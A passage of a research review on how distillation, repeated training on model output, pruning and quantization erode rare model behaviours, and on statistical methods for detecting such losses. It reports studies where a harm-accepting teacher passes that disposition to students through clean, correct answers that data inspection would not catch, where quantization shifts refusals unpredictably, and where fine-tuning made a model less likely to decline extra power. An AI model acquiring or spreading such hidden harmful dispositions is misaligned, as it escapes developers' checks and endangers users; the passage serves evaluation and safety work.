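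Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find subliminal learning when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't essential. They also found it between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design, though the effect was usually far weaker. In the table, a run is a clear transfer if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

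| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came only after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

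In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a trait that matters more than a love of wolves, using training data closer to ordinary distillation. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions and the original then answered the same science and reasoning questions. They kept only the correct answers and used them to train students built on other base models. None of the data contained a harmful request or a refusal.

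The students then played managers who had to choose between meeting a target and avoiding harm to people. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful choice 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, 46% after the original teacher and 31% after the harm-accepting one. For a student based on IBM's Granite, the figures were 52%, 45% and 28%. All the students also got better at science questions, so a developer who checked only their science scores would have been satisfied with every one of them.

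Much of the signal was in the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different next words, many of them as ordinary as "how" and "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training closed 59% of the gap between the two teachers' students for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Having another model reword the answers didn't remove the effect. Later preference training made the students more careful, but those with the harm-accepting teacher remained less careful than the others.

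The transfer was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and the Granite student showed almost none. Students' refusal of openly harmful requests didn't consistently follow the teacher's, even where their management choices did.

These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. The wolf-loving and harm-accepting teachers had active traits, which slightly changed the probabilities of many unrelated words. A well-suppressed ability changes the output much less. The students also had different amounts to learn. Pretraining had already taught some students about wolves and about avoiding harm, so slight changes in the teacher's probabilities can alter how often that knowledge affects their output, but such changes can't teach Korean to a network that starts from random weights.

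A student might pick up a rare behaviour from its teacher, such as voicing doubt, even when the teacher's answers contain no doubts. If the teacher lacks that behaviour, distillation might equally weaken it in a student that had it before. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher had a similar effect through correct answers alone, so a developer who inspected the data for bad examples would have found none.

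### Training on model output again and again

A student can become the next teacher, and text written by models ends up in the training data for later ones. *Technohybridism* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that indiscriminate training on model output makes the rare parts of the original distribution disappear, an effect researchers call model collapse.

The simplest reason a distilled model loses rare behaviours is chance, as in genetic drift. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a die ten times, which has a 16% chance of producing no 2. If that happens, a new die weighted to match those rolls would never land on 2. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) notes that a model may also be unable to represent its training data exactly, in which case errors build up even with plentiful samples.

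How developers sample text from a model can speed this up. *ForTIFAI* (2025) notes that common sampling methods favour likely text, so even a perfect model would produce too much of what is already common. Suppose each generation learns from text sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and the first token again decides whether a reply contains the 3% behaviour. The odds of the behaviour are then raised to the power 1/0.7 each time. Its share falls from 3% to 0.7%, then 0.08%, then 0.004% after three generations, even without random sampling error.

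Researchers disagree about whether this threatens real models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that collapse doesn't occur if developers add generated text to the original data instead of replacing that data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict. In one experiment with generated images, a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising.

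The review also argues that the most alarming results assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round, which they don't. It accepts one danger as real, the loss of rare cases. This is the definition of collapse that matters for minority behaviours, which can keep disappearing even when average error has levelled off.

Keeping the original data prevents a behaviour from vanishing, but the behaviour can still become diluted. If 3% of the original text shows a behaviour, and each round adds as much generated text as there was original text, none of it showing the behaviour, the share falls to 0.6% after four rounds. If the generated text shows the behaviour as often as the original did, the share stays at 3%. The share therefore depends on whether each teacher still shows the behaviour when it writes the next batch.

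## What do pruning and quantization remove first?

A pruned or quantized model is the original network with some weights deleted or rounded, often with no further training, whereas a distilled student learns from its teacher's output. The developer chooses how small to make the model and a formula determines which weights change, but nobody chooses which behaviours to give up. An early study of image classifiers showed that the losses are uneven.

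### Similar accuracy, different answers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 classifiers at each level of pruning and 30 without pruning, all to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They call an image a pruning-identified exemplar if the most common label among the 30 models pruned to a given level differs from the most common label among the 30 unpruned models. Comparing groups of models filters out much of the random variation between training runs.

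| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected unusually strongly or weakly | Exemplars among 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Quantized to 8-bit integers | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

The test for affected classes would flag about 50 of the 1,000 by chance, so the number flagged at 30% pruning is weak evidence of an effect, but the numbers at heavier pruning are far above 50. Quantization did less damage than heavy pruning.

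The exemplars were hard even for an unpruned classifier, which labelled only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they found several objects in 59% of the exemplars and 40% of the other images. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of the others, so some of the changed predictions were no real loss. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression harms the long tail of less frequent cases, but multiple objects and poor labels have more to do with ambiguity than with rarity.

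In *As easy as PIE* (2025), Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues looked for such exemplars in text. They applied eight pruning methods to two older kinds of language model, BERT and BiLSTM, trained to classify film reviews, documents and pairs of sentences. The exemplars tended to be longer texts with harder words. In the document collections, they appeared in both common and rare classes, so belonging to a rare class did not make a text especially vulnerable. Both models only assigned labels, so the study doesn't show what pruning does to generated text.

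In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted how many of a chat model's answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six quantization methods changed average accuracy by 2% or less on seven benchmarks, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. It seems odd that gains and losses nearly cancel, since there are several ways to get a question wrong and only one to get it right.

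Quantization can change many answers with little effect on accuracy, because some wrong answers become right as some right ones become wrong. Wrong answers usually have a smaller margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options, so a small disturbance changes them more often. When Dutta and colleagues quantized Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed on a broad knowledge test. For a model with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, quantization at those rates would change 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 became right, as chance predicts with four options, accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, though nearly 5% of all answers would have switched between right and wrong. In practice more than a third become right, so accuracy changes even less.

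Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, extended the idea to single tokens, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most likely next token changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The median ratio was 1.05. However, a flip occurs only when the most likely token changes. A phrase that a model uses 2% of the time is seldom the most likely continuation, so it could disappear without causing a flip.

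### What the calibration text leaves out

The simplest pruning method deletes the weights closest to zero. Newer methods for language models also run a short calibration text through the network to see which parts it uses. (This has nothing to do with the calibration of a model's confidence.) A method called Wanda gives each weight the score

|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖,

where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over the calibration text. For each output, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. GPTQ, a quantization method, rounds the weights column by column and adjusts those it has not yet rounded, to minimise

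‖WX − ŴX‖²,

the squared difference between the layer's old and new outputs on the calibration text. SparseGPT makes similar adjustments after deleting weights.

These formulas favour whatever is common in the calibration text. Suppose one input is active on every token and another is active, just as strongly, on one token in 10,000. Their norms differ by a factor of √10,000, or 100, so Wanda gives a weight on the rarer input one-hundredth the score of an equally large weight on the common one. If the calibration text never activates an input, Wanda gives all the weights attached to it a score of zero, however large they are.

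Rare patterns are likely to be missing from the text because it is short. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) used 128 passages of 512 tokens from a web collection, or about 65,500 tokens. A pattern that occurs once per million tokens has a 6% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

Compression may remove rare behaviours because the calibration text lacks them. If so, methods guided by calibration text should do different damage from random changes to the weights, which use no text.

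### Seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci tested this on eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged each model by adding noise to its weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons, or removing random layers. They also compressed the models with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. At each level of damage, the models attempted 16 short-answer tasks, such as adding numbers, naming capitals, answering science questions and copying a nonsense word. Wang and Bagci registered their main predictions in advance, with thresholds for success.

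They rescaled each score so that the intact model gets 1 and guessing gets 0, and found that the rescaled score c roughly follows

c = exp(−n × h).

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the task's fragility. When h is 0.5, a task with n = 1 keeps 61% of its score and a task with n = 2 keeps 37%.

Within a model, the tasks that were more fragile under compression also tended to be more fragile under random damage. The median correlation was 0.875, well above the registered threshold of 0.7 and only slightly below the 0.904 between two kinds of random damage. The compression result doesn't depend on a few extreme tasks, since the correlation was still 0.727 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile.

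The methods that use a calibration text made capabilities fail in nearly the same order as random noise did. This is evidence against the idea that gaps in the text determine which capabilities fail first. The gaps could still affect particular rare patterns, which a comparison of 16 broad tasks could easily miss.

### What makes a capability fail early

Three properties predicted the order in which tasks failed: how reliably the uncompressed model does the task, how common the answer is, and how much text the model has to produce.

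Wang and Bagci measured security by the margin, here the gap in log probability between the correct answer and the best wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model. They offer a simple reason. Suppose that damage shifts the gap by a random amount of typical size σ, and that a task has a typical margin μ. An answer survives if the shift does not wipe out its margin, so survival depends only on μ/σ. For this to fit the exponential formula above, fragility must follow a power law,

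n ∝ μ^(−β).

Their estimate of β was close to 2, which means a task with half the margin is about four times as fragile. They made this estimate after seeing the data, so it needs testing on new data.

The study counted how often each answer occurs in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and considered only questions the intact model answered correctly. More common answers survived more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions. The correlation was only 0.08 in a control task where the models looked up codes in the prompt instead of recalling facts. The effect appeared under all seven kinds of damage. When a damaged model gave the wrong capital from the test's list, it usually named one more common than the correct answer.

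The last property is the format of the answer. Under compression, choosing among options was the most robust. Writing the bare answer was 1.4 times as fragile as choosing among options, putting it into JSON (a structured data format) 2.1 times, and writing it twice with a comma between the copies 6.5 times. At intermediate damage, 83% of the failures in the repeated format were formatting errors, and 79% of those still contained the right answer, so many of the failures did not come from lost knowledge.

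How common the answer was mattered least of the three factors. Averaged over all the damage, the share of ability that models kept differed by 0.42 between the easiest and hardest formats, by 0.33 between the most and least secure quarters of the tasks, and by 0.17 between the most and least common quarters of the answers. None of the tasks measured a disposition, such as declining unanswerable questions. If the same pattern holds for dispositions, the most at risk are those where the model only slightly prefers the wanted response, even if its wording is common.

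### Predicting the damage, and where prediction fails

A developer can use these regularities to forecast losses. Wang and Bagci estimated h for each compressed model from four tasks, then predicted accuracy on the other twelve from fragilities measured under random damage. The median error was 0.11 to 0.12, compared with 0.20 to 0.21 for a forecast that assumed the model loses the same fraction of its ability on every task. Fragilities measured on other model families worked almost as well, so a developer may not need to damage the model in question. The errors exceeded the registered target of 0.10, although two runs of the same random damage also differed by about 0.12.

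The order in which models lost capabilities was less general than predicted. Under the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT, different models lost capabilities in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. Under GPTQ, a quantization method, the median correlation between models was 0.095, though only six pairs of models were available for that comparison. Each model still lost capabilities under GPTQ in roughly the same order as it did under random damage.

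The pattern also failed to hold for long answers. Wang and Bagci compared added noise with Wanda pruning in four models, on step-by-step mathematics, programming, following instructions and calling software functions. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position in the order, short of the 12 they had required. Mathematics became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models. The forecast is therefore unproven for much of what people ask assistants to write.

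### Is obscure knowledge spared?

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about rare facts. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and tested them on questions about well-known and obscure entities from the PopQA dataset. The compressed models were still more accurate about the well-known entities, but each model usually kept a larger share of its original accuracy on the obscure ones.

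Under 4-bit quantization, every group's retention was within 5.3 percentage points of the overall figure. The differences were much larger under a form of pruning that deletes a fixed number of weights from every small block, where retention was 23 to 40 points above the overall figure for obscure entities and 4 to 14 points below it for well-known ones.

Wang and Bagci think the two studies disagree because they define rarity differently. Wu and colleagues grouped questions by the popularity of the entity in the question, but a question about an obscure footballer may have a very common answer, such as Brazil. In the capitals task, the capital's frequency predicted survival when the country's frequency was held constant, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. The country's frequency had almost no effect when the capital's frequency was held constant (−0.22 to 0.18).

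Wang and Bagci add that a model knows little about obscure entities, so more of its right answers about them may be lucky guesses of a common answer. Damaged models lean towards common answers, so these guesses would stay correct. Both points are plausible, but Wang and Bagci did not reanalyse the PopQA results, so nobody has shown that they account for the whole difference. The pattern Wu and colleagues found was also less consistent on a second dataset.

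### Calibration text with more rare words

If the calibration text lacks rare words, an obvious remedy is to add them. *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ZipCal, which repeatedly picks the passage that adds the most words not yet covered.

On Llama 3.1 8B, text chosen by ZipCal gave better results than randomly chosen text in 24 of 33 comparisons, covering 11 benchmarks and three compression methods. The average gain was 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on the method, and the largest was 7.4 points, on a test of whether one statement follows from another. These are ordinary benchmarks, so the gains don't show that rare facts or behaviours survive compression better. The number of rare words in the text only weakly predicted the results. About 90% of the pruning decisions were the same with ZipCal as with random text, which fits Wang and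 Bagci's finding that the choice of weights has a limited influence on what fails first.

The selected text matches the rare words of its source better and the common words worse. To see whether this harms ordinary writing, Monaco and colleagues compared the perplexity of models compressed using text from ZipCal and from COLA, a slower selection method that uses the model's own activations. On the same Llama base model quantized with GPTQ, both methods scored 8.09, where lower is better. A version of ZipCal that draws on several kinds of text scored 8.67. With a method that prunes whole components, this version scored 18.52 against COLA's 16.32, but with Wanda it scored slightly better than COLA. They did not report perplexity for randomly selected text, so it is unknown whether ZipCal harms ordinary writing more than usual practice does.

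### Refusals after compression

Models lose facts and benchmark answers in a fairly stable order, but refusals seem to change less predictably. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, quantized three small chat models to 4 bits. Resistance to harmful requests weakened in one, strengthened in another and did not clearly change in the third. The model that complied with fewer harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

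Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the direction of the shift. Neither the number of bits nor the damage to ordinary text predicted what would happen to refusals. Two 4-bit versions of the same model can therefore differ in what they refuse, so a developer has to test the exact version that users will get.

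*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found a more consistent decline in refusals of harmful requests across eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. At 4 bits, these refusals fell by 3.6 points on average, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. Refusals fell significantly in four models, by 18.5 points in one of them, and rose significantly in none. At 8 bits, the average refusal rate rose slightly. Refusals of harmless requests at 4 bits rose by 22 points in one Qwen model and fell by 15 in another.

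Studies may disagree partly because of how they count refusals. Many search replies for stock phrases. In a hand-labelled sample that deliberately included known failures, a typical phrase list found only a third of the refusals, partly because one family of models used a form of apostrophe that the list didn't match. Even a corrected list put the fall in refusals after 4-bit quantization at 4.7 points, compared with 3.6 after adjustment using human labels. That adjustment assumes the automatic labels are wrong equally often before and after quantization, and Abbas and colleagues had too few labelled replies to confirm this.

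They also found that one common 8-bit method gives different answers depending on which prompts are in the same batch. Rearranging the prompts changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers, and in two of six models it changed more answers than quantization itself did. Any churn floor for a model quantized this way has to include this effect.

Developers can also quantize the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for the text so far, without changing the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), 4-bit storage changed the refusal rates of six models by less than 2 percentage points. Mistral-7B's rate went from 63.1% to 61.9%, but the model complied with 15% of the requests it had previously refused and refused others it had previously answered. With 2-bit storage, refusal rates fell to between 6% and 41% in the five models with results at that setting.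 These drops may reflect a general breakdown, since a model damaged badly enough to write nonsense would also stop refusing.

### Confidence after compression

Measurements of confidence are just as mixed. Abbas and colleagues examined 80 changes in calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Eleven changes were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance. Calibration improved in six of the eleven and worsened in five.

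The largest loss occurred in a 135-million-parameter model that could barely distinguish true from false on a set of yes-or-no questions. Quantization cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, and correcting for that shift removed the loss. Quantization had changed which answer the model favoured, but the model's confidence had reflected little knowledge even before that.

In Wu and colleagues' larger models, mild compression turned 22% to 35% of previously correct PopQA answers into wrong ones. The models' median confidence in newly wrong answers stayed around 0.4 to 0.6 under mild to moderate compression. Calibration error would be a poor way to detect this, because it tended to fall with compression. It fell most in models that had collapsed, where confidence and accuracy matched because both were close to zero.

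## How many tests does it take to see that a rare behaviour has gone?

Suppose a developer wants to preserve an assistant's habit of volunteering warnings, such as pointing out that a figure in the user's budget can't be right. The old version does this on 2% of ordinary prompts. Sending a newly trained version 50 prompts and seeing no warnings would prove very little, because the old version would also give none 36% of the time.

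### Counting warnings

A behaviour with probability p is missing from n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a rare solution in a group of samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a tester needs 149 prompts if p is 2% and 299 if p is 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same 299 for harmful outputs, which the developer hopes not to see.

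A behaviour may remain even if a test finds no cases of it. Finding none in n prompts shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. If the new version gives no warnings in 300 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, half the old rate.

Telling two rates apart takes many more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, each version needs about

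n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Change in the rate | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 0 | about 400 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 |

The formula is unreliable when one version shows almost no cases, so the first row comes from an exact test. Existing test sets are often much smaller than the other rows require. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has only a 23% chance of detecting a fall in rate from 1% to 0.5%.

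These numbers also hold only if every reply is marked correctly. If a judge model marks 1% of the replies without a warning as containing one, the measured rates become about 3% and 2%, and the developer needs about 3,900 prompts per version instead of 2,300.

When a test finds no significant difference, the developer should still ask how large a loss it could have missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures this with a range around zero wide enough to contain the 90% confidence interval. Suppose the old version gives 20 warnings and the new one gives 18, in 1,000 prompts each. The interval runs from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.8, so the new version may give less than half as many warnings as the old one.

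### Prompts that call for the behaviour

The easiest improvement is to test only on prompts where a warning might be expected. Suppose that 4% of ordinary prompts contain a mistake and that the old version points out half of them, which gives the 2%. If every test prompt contains a mistake, the old version warns 50% of the time, and a version that has lost half its warnings does so 25% of the time. The same formula then gives about 55 prompts per version.

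The set also needs prompts with no mistake in them, or a model that warns about everything will pass. The result no longer shows how often ordinary users will see a warning. A developer can estimate that rate with importance sampling, which draws the relevant prompts more often than they occur in normal use and then gives each one proportionally less weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method to measure very rare errors. On one template for school arithmetic problems, it estimated failure rates of 0.025% for a version of gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The method works best when the errors or warnings being counted cluster on a few kinds of prompt. If they are spread thinly over all prompts, sampling some kinds more often doesn't help.

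### The same prompts for both versions

Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a warning from any version of the model. Giving both versions the same prompts removes much of this variation from the comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a form of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the versions disagree. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the old version showed the behaviour, and c the number on which only the new one did. If the overall rate hasn't changed, each disagreement is equally likely to count towards b or c.

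In the example, 1,000 ordinary prompts contain about 40 with a mistake. The old version warns on 20 of these and the new one on 10, and by chance they overlap on about 5. That leaves 15 prompts where only the old version warns (b) and 5 where only the new one does (c). Twenty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven in the same direction only 2.1% of the time. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 prompts without pairing and about 1,560 with it. If the new version warned only where the old one had, about 800 would be enough.

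We can learn little from the number of disagreements alone, because even rerunning the same model produces some (the churn floor). Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B with sampling switched off, and 1.3% of its scores changed. Running it on different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. One 8-bit version changed 8.7% of the scores without losing accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and clearly lost accuracy, by 0.8 percentage points. The second version lost accuracy because its changes were split less evenly, with more losses than gains.

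Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping prompts that are unlikely to change, since running them takes compute but adds no evidence. They ran a 12,032-question benchmark ten times and found 5,604 questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. This filter is risky for a rare behaviour because a prompt that draws a warning 2% of the time has an 82% chance of drawing none in ten runs. The filter would therefore discard most of the prompts the developer cares about.

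Combining results from different tasks can also hide a loss confined to one kind of task. For one 8-bit version of Llama, a pooled test over all six benchmarks showed no significant change (p = 0.21). A test based on the benchmark with the clearest drop gave a p-value of 0.014, after correcting for having picked that benchmark out of six.

### Repeated samples are not new prompts

A developer with only 300 prompts might sample each one ten times and treat the result as 3,000 tests. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, though, so they carry less information than that. The usual correction divides the number of answers by

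1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. If the warnings all come from 4% of prompts, as above, ρ is about 0.49 and the 3,000 answers are worth about 555 independent ones. Rewordings of one question raise the same problem. Kaplan used six versions of most questions but treated each question as the independent unit.

Treating related test questions as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the estimate that assumed independence. Miller recommends computing the difference between two models question by question, grouping related questions when estimating the error, and working out in advance how small a difference the test can detect.

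Repeated sampling still helps, up to a point. With K answers to each of n prompts, the variance of the measured rate is

(V + W / K) / n,

where V is the variation between prompts and W the average variation between answers to the same prompt. In the example V is 0.0096 and W is 0.0100, so even unlimited sampling would only halve the variance. Doubling the number of prompts does the same.

It isn't always clear whether published results count prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. The test drew five answers per prompt, but the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have seen one.

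### Reading the probabilities directly

Developers don't need to sample replies when the behaviour shows in a single token. If a model refuses with an opening such as "Sorry", the developer can compare the probability of that token in both versions of the model and see a fall from 2% to 1% on a given prompt without thousands of samples. Miller recommends this method for tests where the first token gives the answer, because it removes the random variation between answers. It works less well for warnings, which can come anywhere in a reply and in many wordings. It fails when a model reasons before answering, because the probability then depends on the particular reasoning the model produced.

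Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely token, so if a warning had a 2% chance of appearing on each prompt, neither version would give it and the comparison would show no loss.

Outsiders often can't see a model's token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them. Those endpoints list only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a rare opening may be missing.

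Probabilities can also help with behaviours too rare to turn up in any practical test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the maximum among many more prompts. They assume that −log p, where p is the probability for the most responsive prompt, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the most responsive of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.1%, and the most responsive of 1,000 has 1%, the forecast is 4.6% for 10,000 prompts and 13% for 100,000.

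Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, extrapolating from at most 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They are accurate enough to suggest that some prompt will still bring out a behaviour that never appeared in the test, but far too rough to show that a rate has halved.

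### Two hundred behaviours and ten false alarms

Most developers want to protect more than one behaviour. If they test 200 at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they should expect about ten false alarms. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each behaviour is tested at the 0.025% level. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but detecting a fall in a behaviour's rate from 2% to 1% then takes about 6,000 prompts per version.

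The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/200, and reports the first k behaviours. For k = 8, the threshold is 0.002. On average, no more than 5% of the reported losses should be false, although some kinds of dependence between the tests can break this guarantee. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this or a stricter correction to every comparison, including those an analyst might have left out of the report.

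Another option is to retest every behaviour flagged in the first round on fresh prompts before concluding that it has changed. Suppose that 5 of the 200 warnings and other behaviours have halved in frequency, from 2% to 1%. A first round at the 5% significance level, with 2,300 prompts per version, should flag about four of these and ten that haven't changed. The developer retests all 14 on new prompts, at a significance level of 5% divided by 14, and accepts a loss only if the first round also showed a loss. The chance of confirming any of the ten false alarms is below 4%. With about 4,200 new prompts per version, each real loss that is retested has an 80% chance of being confirmed, so about three of the original five should pass both rounds.

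The test must use new prompts, not just new answers to the old ones. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* keeps all answers to a prompt on the same side of the split, because similar answers on both sides could make a coincidence look like a confirmed result. New prompts also correct exaggerated estimates. In Kaplan's preliminary run, training on harmful medical advice seemed to make a model about 18 percentage points less likely to decline extra power or resources. On newly written questions, the drop was 12 points.

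Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied methods in which a language model proposes the behaviours. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of the patterns that existing methods reported were false. Using half the queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them brought the false share down to around the 10% target, but cut true discoveries by 36% on average for the same total number of queries.

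### Has anything changed at all?

Some tests compare all of a model's answers at once, without a list of behaviours. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both models and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Writing S for the average similarity, their measure is

S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new).

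The statistic is close to zero if answers from different models are as alike as answers from the same model. A tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, recomputing the statistic each time, to see how large a value chance could produce.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and hidden watermarks. In 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. The test also detected when a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

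That sensitivity is also why an alarm doesn't identify what changed. A new version that punctuates differently could set it off while still giving every warning. The opposite error, missing a real loss of warnings, is also likely, because squared distances like this one barely grow when one answer in a hundred changes.

These tests are more useful to customers, who may not be told when a model changes, than to the developer, who already knows. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and track the probabilities of the first token of its reply. This can detect one step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the returned token, not the probabilities. Customers can rerun the specific tests when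 any of these methods detects a change.

### Keeping the tests for the next version

Software engineers rerun a fixed set of checks whenever they change a program, a practice called regression testing. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) apply it to text classifiers in *Alteron*. Their tool alters labelled examples in ways that should have a known effect. For instance, an extra space shouldn't change the predicted label, while adding "not" to a film review should reverse it. The tool stores the old version's results, runs the new version on the same examples, and compares results only where both versions classified the unaltered text correctly. It blocks the release if the pass rate falls by more than a set amount on a check that the developer has marked as essential.

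Hossain and colleagues retrained, distilled and quantized a classifier, and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Distillation caused the most and quantization only one. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of predictions that stayed the same when an extra space was added fell from 69% to 45%. Such checks are simple for a classifier because it gives one label per text. For an assistant that warns half the time, the suite would have to store rates over many prompts and use the paired test, instead of a pass or fail on each prompt. Developers should also keep some prompts in reserve, because prompts they have used to choose between versions no longer provide a fresh test.

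The tests have to cover the settings in which people use the model. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, how often they declined extra power or resources differed by 1.2 percentage points, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points.

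## How can developers find a loss they did not think to test for?

Developers can test only for losses they think of, such as missing warnings, and some losses are too odd for anyone to have listed. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports one in Anthropic's models involving doctests, which are short worked examples in a Python function's documentation that also serve as tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept every doctest in the code it handled, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. A team that upgraded to Haiku 3.5 could have lost its tests even if the code was as good as before.

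Developers can use model diffing to look for unexpected changes without a fixed list of tests. Some methods compare what two models write, and others compare their internal activity or the probabilities they give to each token.

### Comparing the answers

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers. Both start with one answer from each model to each of 1,000 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

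In one method, a language model reads each pair of answers from models A and B and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose". The researchers replace the models' names with a neutral placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. Software groups similar descriptions, and the language model sums up each group as a single hypothesis. If at least 65% of the differences in a group point to the same model, the researchers attribute the behaviour to that model. Otherwise they drop the group.

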